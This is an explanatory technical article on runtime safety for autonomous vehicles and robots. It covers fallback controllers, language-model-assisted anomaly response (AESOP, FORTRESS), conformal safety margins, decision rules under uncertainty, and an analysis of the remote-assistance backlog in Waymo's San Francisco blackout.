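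The test of the whole system used a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 6 metres of the runway's centreline. Its neural network was trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the tests included rain, snow and darkness. The anomaly score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, the aircraft stayed within its limits in all 900 test runs with the allowed risk set at 10%. Over 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended off the runway.

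These are good results, but the calibration and test runs had the same mix of weather. If the failures in service differ from those in calibration by a total variation distance of 0.05, a 10% limit rises to 15%.

### Using a language model to choose the fallback

A fixed fallback is a poor response to some alarms, because an unfamiliar object may be harmless or may be sitting on the emergency landing site. A large language model can often assess such a scene without task-specific training, but it may take seconds to do so.

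*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) addresses the delay with a system called AESOP. A small language model turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers, which AESOP compares with those for scenes from earlier safe operation. If the scene is too different from these earlier scenes, AESOP sends the description to a larger model, which decides whether to continue and, if not, which fallback to use.

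While AESOP waits for an answer, it keeps several fallbacks available by planning one path to each recovery region. All the paths must begin with the same actions, which last as long as the answer may take. In practice the drone slows down, because at high speed it would soon be unable to reach some of the regions.

| Step | Average time | Distance covered at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects in the image | 0.025 s | 0.4 m |
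| Scoring the scene with a small model (MPNet) | 0.028 s | 0.4 m |
| Planning the paths | 0.023 s | 0.3 m |
| Reasoning with GPT-3.5 | 3.1 s | 47 m |
| Reasoning with GPT-4 | 18.9 s | 283 m |

In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP always reached the recovery region that the language model chose. The earlier fallback-safe controller, which ignored the model's delay, succeeded in 23% of the flights, and a controller that started planning only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. However, the simulation gave the model 1.5 seconds to answer, half the average time that Sinha and colleagues later measured for GPT-3.5. Newer models may be faster, but a controller has to allow for the slowest likely answer, including network delays.

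The 100% also does not measure whether the model chose correctly. In a separate test on written descriptions of scenes around an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones. The best of AESOP's text-based detectors flagged 95% of the dangerous scenes in a driving simulator. If the 89% and 95% rates applied to one system and the errors were independent, it would call for a fallback in about 85% of dangerous scenes.

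*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, which does most of its slow reasoning before an alarm. A vision-language model periodically looks for places that match a general fallback such as "empty flat roofs", and the robot stores their coordinates. Another model lists broad kinds of danger, such as high temperature or being near a person.

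FORTRESS then converts descriptions of places and dangers into lists of numbers. A place counts as unsafe if its description is closer to that of a danger than descriptions from safe operation usually are. This comparison can distinguish a ladder from a person standing on one, even though the robot has never recorded an accident with either. After an alarm, a conventional planner searches for a path that avoids the unsafe areas and leads to a stored place, so the robot does not have to wait for a large model.

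The table compares FORTRESS with reasoning models that judged each description directly. The scores are balanced accuracies. The first three rows differ only in the model that converts text into numbers.

| Method | Boat (synthetic) | Car (synthetic) | Walking robot (real data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI | 81% | 90% | 66% |
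| o3-mini, asked directly | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| o4-mini, asked directly | 76% | 86% | 85% |

FORTRESS's main advantage over the slower models is that it gives a similarly accurate answer much sooner. Averaged over the three settings, the best single version of FORTRESS scores 86% and o3-mini scores 84%. Ganai and colleagues conclude that FORTRESS is more accurate than the slower models, which is true if engineers choose the best text model for each setting. To know which one is best, however, engineers would need labelled examples of danger.

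### When the fallback depends on the same perception

When a car's software misses a pedestrian, the mistake can mislead the monitor, the decision module and the fallback. Language models do not solve this problem. AESOP and FORTRESS both use an object detector to describe the scene, so a pedestrian the detector misses never appears in the description. The 95% figure for AESOP leaves out such mistakes because the model received a correct list of objects.

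Fallback-safe predictive control avoids the problem by barring the fallback from using the learned perception. The taxiing aircraft needs only a speed measurement to brake to a stop on an empty runway. But the method assumes that the remaining sensors are always accurate, and few fallbacks can work with so little information. For example, a car has to detect a cyclist to steer around them.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on what any decision module can do with incomplete information. Suppose the road is either clear or has a pedestrian on it, and driving on is safe only if it is clear. Let α be the chance that the module allows the car to drive on when the pedestrian is there, and β the chance that it stops the car when the road is clear. Let δ be the total variation distance between the sensor readings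 in the two cases. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the readings are the same in both cases, δ is 0, and a car that drives on 99% of the time when the road is clear will also drive on at least 99% of the time when the pedestrian is there. To cut α to 0.1% while keeping β at 1%, the sensors would need a δ of at least 0.989, so they would have to distinguish the two cases almost perfectly. Adding a radar might achieve this, but a better algorithm using the same readings cannot.

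The system can still be safe without resolving the doubt. Wan and colleagues describe three ways:

- Engineers can rule out the dangerous case in advance, for example by fencing off the road.
- The system can restrict itself to actions that are safe in every case it cannot exclude.
- If no such action exists, it can hand over to a fallback that engineers have already checked for all of those cases.

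The last option shifts the difficulty to finding a safe fallback. Full braking protects a pedestrian even if the car has not detected one, but stopping can be harmful, for instance in fast traffic.

When the system restricts its actions, the way the decision module checks them also affects safety. Many planners propose one manoeuvre after another until the module accepts one. If the module wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe manoeuvres and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten unsafe manoeuvres is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. After 50 it is 92%. Wan and colleagues propose that the module instead first compute the full set of actions that are safe in every state within the uncertainty range, and that the planner choose only from that set.

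If this calculation contains no random step, the chance of a safety violation during a trip is at most

Γ + η

where Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the estimated range, and η is the chance that the checks made before deployment do not hold. The limit applies to any main controller, even one designed to defeat the module. Simplex in its original form is the special case in which the system knows its state exactly, so Γ is zero.

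Γ has to cover every uncertain quantity for the whole trip. If a car has separate 95% ranges for 13 independent quantities, the chance that all 13 ranges are right at a given moment is only 51%. A conformal range calibrated with one controller may also be wrong for another, because the other controller can take the car into different situations. Nobody knows Γ in unforeseen conditions, so the theorem shows what an uncertainty estimate has to achieve but doesn't provide one.

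### Switching back

The system also needs a rule for returning control to the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which stay with the fallback until a specified release condition is met, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the system is back in the safe set. An unlatched system can switch back and forth rapidly. For example, a car that brakes at the edge of its recoverable set soon regains a little room, so the main controller speeds up again and the fallback has to brake again. The repeated switching wears out the machinery and jolts the passengers.

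One remedy is to use different thresholds for switching to the fallback and switching back. The car in the braking example might switch to the fallback at 30 metres and return to the main controller only at 40. Musau and colleagues use a waiting period instead. The main controller has to propose safe commands for 30 control periods in a row, or 1.5 seconds, before it can drive again. A faulty sensor would affect all 30 results, though, so they are weaker evidence than 30 independent ones.

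After a perception failure, it is harder to know when to return control. Fallback-safe predictive control never returns it, so an aircraft that has braked for a passing shower stays on the runway until someone intervenes. AESOP resumes the task if the language model classifies the anomaly as harmless. In one test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the detector, but the model classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned.

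Sinha and colleagues suggest that such a system could learn from these judgements, so that the same harmless object does not trigger the slow model again. This would reduce delays. However, GPT-4 dismissed 11% of the dangerous cases in the air-taxi test, and if AESOP stored one of those as harmless, it might not raise an alarm the next time.

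## Adjusting speed, distance and sensing to the uncertainty

An autonomous system can respond to moderate uncertainty without the drastic step of handing control to a fallback. If a car's estimate of the distance to a pedestrian is slightly uncertain, the car can slow down, leave more room or collect more sensor data while it keeps driving.

The stopping condition d ≥ vτ + v² / (2b) limits the speed v for a given distance d. With braking b of 5 m/s² and a delay τ of 0.5 seconds, a car can drive at up to 35 mph if a pedestrian is known to be exactly 33 metres ahead. If the distance estimate may be off by five metres, the calculation has to use 28 metres, and the limit falls to 32 mph. With a possible error of 15 metres, it falls to 25 mph. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) describes an off-road vehicle that adapts in a similar way. Its more cautious version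 reached top speed only on a wider trail with a clear view ahead.

### Where the system handles the estimate

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) compares four ways to build such adjustments into a system. Its example is a vehicle that follows another in a platoon and must be able to stop if the leader brakes hard. The better the leader's grip on the road, the sooner it can stop and the larger the gap has to be. At 20 m/s, a leader stops in 18.5 metres on a road with a friction coefficient of 1.1 and in 22.7 metres on a road with 0.9, so the gap must be about 4 metres larger when the leader has the higher friction. The dangerous mistake is therefore to underestimate the leader's friction, because the follower then leaves too small a gap.

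An "uncertainty handler" sits between the learned model that estimates friction and the component that calculates the safe gap, so engineers do not have to change the brake controller. The simplest handler, the uncertainty supervisor, receives one friction value and the chance that it is too low. If that chance is acceptable, the supervisor passes the value on. Otherwise, it substitutes the worst case, 1.1. The safety margin selector instead receives a whole distribution and picks the lowest value whose chance of being too low is acceptable. Each handler also has an adaptive version, in which the acceptable chance depends on the situation. In the simulation, the acceptable chance was one in 100,000 when a driver was supervising and one in a million otherwise.

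Suppose the estimate is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the errors follow a bell curve. To limit the chance that the true value is higher than the value used to one in a million, the margin selector adds 4.75 standard deviations and uses about 0.9. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same rule would give more than 1.1, so the estimate would be no better than assuming the worst case.

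| Pattern | Average gap, 0.1 s reaction time | Average gap, 0.8 s reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Always assume the worst case | 14.7 m | 33.4 m |
| Use the estimate with one fixed uncertainty | 13.7 m | 32.4 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.6 m | 31.3 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.3 m | 31.0 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.6 m | 29.3 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.4 m | 29.0 m |

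The best pattern shortened the gap by 29% with an automatic controller's reaction time and by 13% with a human's. Passing on the whole distribution saved 2 metres, while adapting to the situation, whose value Groß and colleagues emphasise, saved only about 0.3 metres.

These savings assume that the uncertainty estimates are exactly right, even for errors that happen once in a million cases, which is very hard to establish by testing alone. The assumed weather conditions also add up to 465 days a year, so the averages are only illustrative.

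Another risk of adaptive thresholds is that engineers could divide driving into so many narrow situations that each one looks harmless. The car safety standard ISO 26262 warns against this.

With several uncertain inputs, engineers can divide the acceptable chance among them. If ten inputs share a chance of one in a million, each gets one in ten million, so a supervisor would substitute the worst case more often. Engineers can instead carry all the distributions through the calculation and apply a single handler to the resulting safe gap. This wastes less of the acceptable chance, but the calculation must then account for how the errors depend on each other, which Groß and colleagues leave as an open problem.

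### Keeping clear of people who may move

A planner also needs a margin around its predictions of where people will go. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, add a conformal error range to the distance that the car must keep:

‖p − ŷ‖ ≥ ε + C

Here p is the car's planned position at some future moment, ŷ is the pedestrian's predicted position at that moment, ε is the required safety distance and C is the error range for predictions that far ahead. If ε is 2 metres and C is 1.5 metres, the planned path has to stay at least 3.5 metres from the predicted position. The true distance is then at least 2 metres whenever the prediction error is no more than 1.5 metres.

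Uncertainty about a pedestrian's future position grows the further ahead the planner predicts, because the pedestrian has more chances to turn or speed up. The planner therefore uses model predictive control, making each new plan from fresh observations of the pedestrians. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot that balances on a ball, enlarging each obstacle by a different amount at every step of the plan.

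Lindemann and colleagues limit the risk over a whole trip by dividing the allowed miss rate by the number of steps. For a 5% miss rate over 30 steps, each range may miss only 0.17% of the time, which requires at least 599 calibration recordings.

They tested the planner in CARLA, at an intersection with four pedestrians. The car came closer than the safety distance in one of 100 runs, while the target allowed five. However, the formal guarantee does not fully cover the system they tested. They calibrated the ranges for 15 seconds of a 30-second run and, for each look-ahead time, used the smallest range they had calculated. They also let the planner violate the distance constraint at a penalty, because otherwise it sometimes had no solution.

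The method also assumes that the car does not influence the pedestrians. A pedestrian may stop or step back when a car approaches, and the calibration recordings then no longer represent that person's behaviour. A follow-up, *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024), addresses the cases where the planner finds no solution. Its planner keeps a valid plan available at every later step and uses tighter prediction ranges.

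### Assuming the worst only after an alarm

Conformal ranges calibrated on ordinary pedestrians are too narrow for someone who behaves very differently. Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager therefore change the margin when an ensemble's predictions start to disagree (*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, 2024).

In one system, ten small networks predict where a pedestrian will walk. While they agree, the planner avoids the average predicted path. When they disagree by more than a calibrated threshold, it instead avoids everywhere the pedestrian could reach at a maximum speed of 4.5 m/s. After two seconds, this area is a circle with a radius of 9 metres, wider than the test road, which is 7.2 metres across.

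For each planner, the pedestrian crossed normally in 10 of the 20 simulations. In the other 10, the pedestrian walked normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car, as if trying to cause a crash for insurance money.

| What the planner avoids | Passed the pedestrian in normal runs | Avoided collisions when the pedestrian ran at the car |
|---|---|---|
| Average path predicted by the ensemble | 70% | No |
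| Conformal range, as in Lindemann and colleagues | 60% | No |
| Everywhere the pedestrian could reach | 0% | Yes |
| Predicted path, or everywhere reachable after an alarm | 60% | Yes |

Only the adaptive planner both made progress and avoided every collision. Its performance was lower, at 60% against 70%, a difference of one run out of ten.

The detector raised a false alarm at 4.4% of normal moments and recognised 91.3% of the dangerous ones. All its misses came in the first two checks after the pedestrian changed direction. This delay lasted roughly 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 10 m/s travels 4 metres. In a separate test with a larger prediction network and real traffic recordings, the detector flagged 13.9% of ordinary pedestrians and missed 8.3% of those altered to run at the car. If the errors were independent, a car passing ten ordinary pedestrians would have a 78% chance of at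 least one false alarm. Contreras and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case planner may be too cautious in crowded places.

The change can also be gradual. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) shifts weight from a learned driving policy to a rule-based safety policy as uncertainty rises. It measures uncertainty by how widely the most promising plans spread out, but that spread can come from something as harmless as disagreement between controllers.

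### What wider margins cost in a crowd

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, measured how many collisions such margins prevent and how much time they add. Their simulated robot crosses a 12-by-12-metre area with 20 people in it. It adjusts its error ranges with a version of Gibbs and Candès' adaptive method, which suits this task because the robot soon observes where each person went.

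The study compared three versions of the same learned controller. The first has no uncertainty estimates. The second receives the error ranges as an extra input. The third also receives them, and its training limits how far it may intrude into those ranges.

| Crowd | Collisions: no estimates | Collisions: ranges as input | Collisions: ranges and limit | Travel time: no estimates | Travel time: ranges and limit |
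|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 7.3% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 12.9 s | 17.5 s |
| A fifth of the people rushing | 25.8% | 23.0% | 12.8% | 13.3 s | 18.3 s |
| People in tight groups | 28.9% | 16.9% | 5.7% | 14.9 s | 20.2 s |

Giving the controller the ranges helped much less than training it to stay out of them. The safest version took more than a third longer to reach its goal, and it still collided on about one trip in eight among rushing people.

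Part of the lost time comes from the shape of the margin. A circle has to be large enough for the biggest errors in every direction, even if most errors lie along the direction in which someone is walking. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) uses ellipses that stretch in the direction of recent errors. In tests with crossing and merging crowds, the ellipses covered 60% less area than the circles on average and contained the person's true position more often.

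| Crowd | Collisions: Yao and colleagues' method | Collisions: Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| People crossing the robot's path | 26.8% | 21.4% |
| People merging into one stream | 19.9% | 13.3% |
| People speeding up during the trip | 30.1% | 24.3% |

The robot also reached its goal sooner in all four crowds but spent more time close to people. The ranges often failed in unfamiliar crowds. When people crossed the robot's path, the ranges contained a person's next position 81% of the time on average, against a target of 90%, and at one point only 74%. This is partly because Li and colleagues cap the size of the ranges.

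### When no safe path is left

Safety margins may need a cap because they can otherwise fill all the available space. Suppose the robot and each of the 20 people have a radius of 0.3 metres. With an error range of 0.5 metres, each person blocks a circle with a radius of 1.1 metres for the robot's centre, or 3.8 square metres. Together they block up to 76 of the 144 square metres. With an error range of 1 metre, the circles total 161 square metres, which exceeds the whole area, and the only free space left is in gaps between overlapping circles. The robot may then stop and wait for a gap that never opens, which researchers call the freezing robot problem.

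The same thing can happen on roads, and *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) points out that the required clearance can exceed the width of the road. Planners that avoid every possible movement are especially prone to freezing because they treat a very unlikely swerve the same as a likely one. A collision rate is therefore hard to interpret without the share of trips the planner completes. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) reports the two separately, since its planner may find no path through the reduced free space even when a safe one exists.

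Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a robot to keep moving through crowds of more than two people per square metre. They reduced the penalty for being close to people as the crowd became denser. The robot reached its goal in over 99% of runs, but only 86% of runs were free of collisions. That collision rate might be tolerable for a small, slow robot with soft edges, but it would usually be better for a car to freeze than to risk hitting someone.

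### Weighing the expected costs

A planner with a strict distance limit can run out of permitted actions. An expected-cost rule always selects one, because it weighs the possible harm of each action against the time it loses. Suppose, with invented costs, that a collision costs 1,000 units. Slowing down costs 0.5 units in lost time and halves the expected harm, and stopping costs 3 units and removes the risk. If p is the probability of a failure when the car continues, the expected costs are

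continue: 1000p

slow down: 0.5 + 500p

stop: 3

Continuing is cheapest when p is below 0.1%, slowing down is cheapest between 0.1% and 0.5%, and stopping is cheapest above that.

| Probability of failure | Continue | Slow down | Stop | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 | Continue |
| 0.2% | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | Slow down |
| 0.68% | 6.8 | 3.9 | 3 | Stop |

The last two probabilities come from the earlier assurance-case example, before and after adding doubt about the driving conditions. With these costs, the car should slow down on the estimate without that doubt and stop on the estimate that includes it.

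The costs matter as much as the probability. If a collision cost 10,000 units, the car should stop at any probability above 0.05%, including 0.2%. If it cost 10 units to stop, as it might on a motorway, the car should stop only above 1.9%.

The rule also does not limit the total risk. At a probability of 0.2%, slowing down leaves a 0.1% chance of a collision, so a car that slowed down in 1,000 such situations would have one collision on average. Engineers would probably need to combine the rule with a fixed limit on acceptable risk.

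Some planners use a rougher version of this trade-off. *World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict the effects of their actions, describes "pessimistic" planners that subtract a penalty from each action's expected reward. The penalty is λ times the disagreement within an ensemble, so a larger λ makes the planner more cautious. Engineers have to find a suitable λ by trial and error because disagreement is not a probability.

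### Looking again before deciding

The 0.68% estimate averages a 90% chance of familiar conditions, where the failure probability is 0.2%, with a 10% chance of unfamiliar ones, where it is 5%. Without more information, the best action is to stop, at a cost of 3. If another sensor could establish which situation the car was in, the car would slow down in the first case and stop in the second. The expected cost would be

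0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.65

The information is therefore worth 1.35 units, and the car should look again if the loss from doing so is smaller. Even a sensor that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time would be worth about 1 unit. But looking takes time, so the car may have to slow down while it looks.

Rueß and Burton's braking system directs more sensing at a car whose position is uncertain. A robot can also move to learn more. In *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026), a robot arm deliberately touches a surface, because feeling which finger makes contact narrows down its position. *PRISM* (2026) plans in two phases, first reducing a robot's uncertainty about its position and then moving it past obstacles that the planner treats as larger than they are.

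Gathering information can also help a planner that would otherwise freeze. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that must keep different distances from different objects, such as 1 metre from trees and 3 metres from cars. The robot divides its map into small cells and uses conformal prediction to give each cell a set of possible labels. If a cell might contain a tree or a car, the robot stays 3 metres away. If these distances leave no path to the goal, the robot explores, still keeping them, until better views rule out enough labels to open a path.

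The guarantee covers wrong labels but not objects that the sensors miss. Sundarsingh and colleagues assume that a cell within sensor range is empty if it produces no measurement. A robot that failed to detect a car would therefore treat the car's cell as empty and not look again.

### When the probability is doubtful

For a single choice between actions, the expected-cost rule uses only the average of the possible probabilities, so the car should treat the 0.68% average like a known probability of 0.68%. But the 5% used to calculate that average is little more than a guess. If the true figure were 1%, the average would be 0.28%, and the car should slow down instead of stopping.

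Under a worst-case rule, engineers give a range for p instead of choosing an average, and the car takes the action whose highest possible loss is lowest. If p lies between 0.05% and 0.6%, the highest possible loss is 6 units for continuing, 3.5 for slowing down and 3 for stopping, so the car stops. With these losses, it stops whenever the top of the range is above 0.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below 0.5% takes about 600 failure-free trials in similar situations. No such trials exist for an unforeseen situation, so a car that always followed this rule would stop whenever it met something new.

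Minimax regret is a less cautious alternative. It compares each action with the best one for the true value of p, and picks the action whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Over the same range, stopping could be up to 2.5 units worse than the best action, continuing up to 3 and slowing down only 0.5, so the car slows down. This seems more sensible here, but it still depends on the ends of the range. If p could be as high as 5%, slowing down could be 22.5 units worse than stopping, and the car should stop.

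Li and colleagues use conditional value at risk, a compromise between the average and the worst case. They score each training trip for unsafe behaviour, with higher scores being worse, and increase the penalty for such behaviour when the average of the worst 5% of recent trips is too high. If 95 of 100 trips score 1 and five score 60, the overall average is about 4, but the average of the worst 5% is 60. This training method accounted for most of the fall in collisions in the merging and speeding-up crowds, while the ellipses contributed more in the crossing crowd.

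All these rules need uncertainty estimates that rise when the system is likely to be wrong. *ELLIPSE* (2026) tested robots planning paths around obstacles such as stair handrails, and found that an uncertainty-aware planner still ran into them when its prediction network was confident and wrong. Adding altered scenes to the network's training data reduced the problem.

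## Asking a person for help, and what happened in robotaxi fleets

A person can sometimes resolve uncertainty that a car's sensors cannot. For example, a remote assistant who sees an unlit traffic light through the car's cameras may realise at once that the power is out. But asking a person takes longer than taking another sensor reading, and it works only if someone is free to answer.

### Deciding when to ask

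*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. KnowNo uses conformal prediction to set the confidence level below which a robot asks for help, so engineers don't have to guess it.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The robot's language model lists possible actions and gives each a probability. KnowNo discards the unlikely ones. If one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

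To decide what counts as unlikely, engineers run the model on calibration instructions and record 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct action. With 99 instructions and a target success rate of 85%, they take the 85th smallest of these scores. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gave 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, the robot would keep both actions and ask which bowl to use. If only a plastic bowl were on the counter and the model gave it 0.9, the robot would go ahead without asking.

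In simulation and on real robots, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the alternatives. Language models have improved so much since 2023 that these figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the rule for asking is still useful.

Later work has tried to target the questions better. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac give the language model worked examples of when an instruction is ambiguous, which reduces unnecessary questions. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) adapts the threshold during operation, even though the robot learns the right answer only when a person responds.

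KnowNo's guarantee assumes that new instructions resemble the calibration set and that the person answers correctly. It limits how often the robot makes mistakes, but not how often it asks for help. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the model might give three actions a probability of 0.3 each, and the robot would ask every time. One person can probably answer one such robot's questions, but a company with hundreds of cars has to share its staff among them.

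A car should therefore consider the harm from waiting when it decides whether to ask for help. Suppose a car that crosses an intersection without asking has a 0.02% chance of a crash, and a crash counts as 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.2 units. If a person's confirmation would remove the risk and each minute of waiting counts as 0.1 units, the car should ask when it expects an answer within two minutes. A 30-second wait adds only 0.05 units, but a ten-minute wait adds 1 unit, five times the harm that asking prevents. A car that assumes every answer takes 30 seconds will keep asking however long the queue becomes.

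### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

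But some cars asked a remote assistant to confirm that they could proceed, then waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

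| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals fail |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arrive at the substation that caused the outage and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
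| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, but a stalled Waymo car blocks its route and delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters are on their way to a second fire, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of problems than at any other time that day |

Suspending the service stopped new trips but did not remove the cars already on the streets. The incident at 2:20 pm happened well before requests surged, so the queue for remote assistance probably does not explain every blocked road.

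Waymo reports that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. It logged 1,593 "stoppage events", or nearly two per car. The state defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure almost certainly counts stops instead of cars. SFMTA correctly describes it as a count of stops.

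A smaller discrepancy concerns the number of cars that someone had to retrieve. Waymo states that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on, which leaves at most 63 retrievals. SFCTA reports this maximum as a minimum, "at least 63".

Even the correct counts do not show how many cars blocked a road while waiting for an answer. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and some of the cars that staff retrieved were parked out of the way. Waymo also points out that a car may not have needed the help it received.

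### How one cause overwhelmed the staff

Waymo has not published the number of requests, and at a city hearing in March 2026 its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. Hypothetical figures can still show how the queue could form.

Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, and on an ordinary day each requests help once every two hours, which is about seven requests a minute across the fleet. If 20 staff spend 30 seconds on each request, they can answer 40 a minute, about six times the usual demand. As long as the requests are independent of each other, the number in a minute will usually be within two or three of the average, so a queue will almost never form.

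Now suppose a blackout makes every car ask once every ten minutes. The fleet makes 80 requests a minute and the staff still clear 40, so the queue at first grows by 40 cars a minute. Growth then slows, because a waiting car makes no new requests. With W cars waiting,

new requests per minute = (800 − W) / 10

This falls to 40 when W reaches 400. Half the fleet is then stopped, and each car waits ten minutes for a 30-second answer. About 250 cars would be waiting after the first ten minutes.

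| Driving time between a car's requests | Requests per minute at the start | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Time until an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 7 | 3 | 30 seconds |
| 30 minutes | 27 | 13 | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 160 | 600 | 15 minutes |

Requests can quadruple from their ordinary level without causing a noticeable delay, but if they then triple, half the fleet stops. This would fit Waymo's account that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals for the first few hours and that the backlog began at about 5 pm.

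Cars in a fleet can all request help at once because they face the same power cut, just as networks in an ensemble can share an error. It would therefore be a mistake to choose the number of staff from the average rate of requests and assume that the requests are independent. An uncertainty estimate could be perfectly calibrated for each car and still not show this risk. If each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of requesting help in a given minute, the average is eight requests per minute whether the cars make requests independently or all 800 make them together once every 100 minutes.

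The order in which staff answer the cars also matters. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars first. If a fifth of the answers in the example went to boxed-in cars, only 32 cars a minute would drive away, and the number waiting would rise from 400 to 480.

Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He calls this speculation and says the cars may instead have lost their wireless connection or rejected the assistants' suggestions as unsafe. Waymo's later statement about a backlog fits the first of these three explanations best, though it does not show how well the company managed the queue.

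### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so that staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there receive this information and make fewer requests.

Hundreds of cars may need the same piece of information because their doubts share a cause. By marking the region, staff can supply it once instead of answering each car separately. In the invented example, if the marker cut each car's requests from one every 10 minutes to one every 30, the original 20 staff could keep up. Without the marker, answering 80 requests a minute would take 40 staff, of whom only three or four would be busy on an ordinary day.

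The marker also makes the cars less cautious, since they cross more dark signals without a person's confirmation. This is reasonable if most confirmations were unnecessary, and the 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could usually handle dark signals without help. However, Waymo has not published how often an assistant told a car to wait, so readers cannot judge what the checks were preventing.

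The remedy is also specific to blackouts. After an earthquake, damaged roads, fires and failed phone networks could make vehicles uncertain for many reasons at once, and a marker for dark signals would address only some of them. A more general system might group similar requests for help and alert staff to any sudden increase, even before anyone knew the cause.

### Harm from cars that stop

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. In at least four incidents, first responders moved stalled cars themselves, and Waymo knew of two such cases.

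The city cautions that these records probably leave out many incidents, because staff kept them to run emergency services, not to study robotaxis. Delays caused by the cars are also hard to separate from those caused by the blackout.

The same power cut also strained the emergency backup. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it spent on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The city had about 40% more 911 calls than average that day.

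At the second fire, the city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 pm telling companies to keep their cars away, but a car still blocked one of the fire units. A dispatcher who called the hotline about it was on hold at 5:45 and still on hold at 5:53.

A fallback controller often just stops the car. A stationary car always meets the stopping condition used earlier, because it needs no distance to stop. An assurance measure for the claim "this car will not hit anything" could therefore be close to 100% while the car blocked an ambulance. To cover that harm, engineers would need a separate claim that the car will not obstruct traffic or emergency services.

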